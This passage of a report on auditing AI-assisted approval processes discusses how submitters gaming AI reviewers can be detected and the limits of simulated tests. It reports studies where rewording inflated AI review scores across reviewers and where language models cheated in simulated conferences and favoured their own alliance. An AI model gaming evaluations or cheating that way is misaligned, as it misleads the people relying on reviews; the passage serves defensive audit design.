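Staff can't distinguish the last two cases from the reviewers' verdicts alone. In the last case, at least 26 of the 65 approved filings are unsound. Staff should also check a sample of filings from the learning phase. The warning sign is an approval rate that rises with the number of attempts while audited quality stays flat. Small changes could be due to chance, because the margin of error on a difference between two groups of 100 filings is about 14 percentage points.

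Another AI reviewer's score can't replace the audit. *AppliedScientist* (2026) reports that repeated revision raised papers' average score from 5.37 to 6.53 and that a second AI reviewer also scored the revised papers higher. It takes this as evidence that the papers themselves improved. That may be right, but Li, Zhang and colleagues found that gains from rewording alone can also carry over from one AI reviewer to another.

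If the submitter games the combined defences, the gatekeeper can change one defence at a time and repeat the test. AI reviewers are good enough for cheap early trials, as long as people judge the final version.

### What a simulation can't show

A simulated submitter is only as capable as its designers make it. In *From Player to Master* (2026), agents that simply kept their full history did little better than agents without memory, while agents trained to manage their memory did best. A simulated attack may therefore fail only because the submitter's memory system was poor. A successful attack is more informative because it proves that at least one submitter can game the approval process.

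Gatekeepers also can't use a simulation to predict how many real operators will try to game the review. In Li and colleagues' simulated conferences, two language models cheated at very different rates under the same rules. The models were also biased against researchers outside their alliance. A program that only maximised its own payoff didn't show this bias, so a simulation based on payoffs alone would have missed it.

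A test copy of the approval process also leaves out some risks. Nobody bribes its reviewers or leaks its guidelines, and no applicant has a real business to lose when the registry threatens a suspension. It also leaves out honest applicants who would give up after a confusing letter. The reviewers may be more careful than usual if they know a test is under way.

Covert tests like GAO's avoid that last problem because the reviewers don't know about them. The registry could mix invented applications into its real queue each year, provided it has legal authority and a senior official who can stop any approval from taking effect. It should keep the number small, since every invented application delays a real one.
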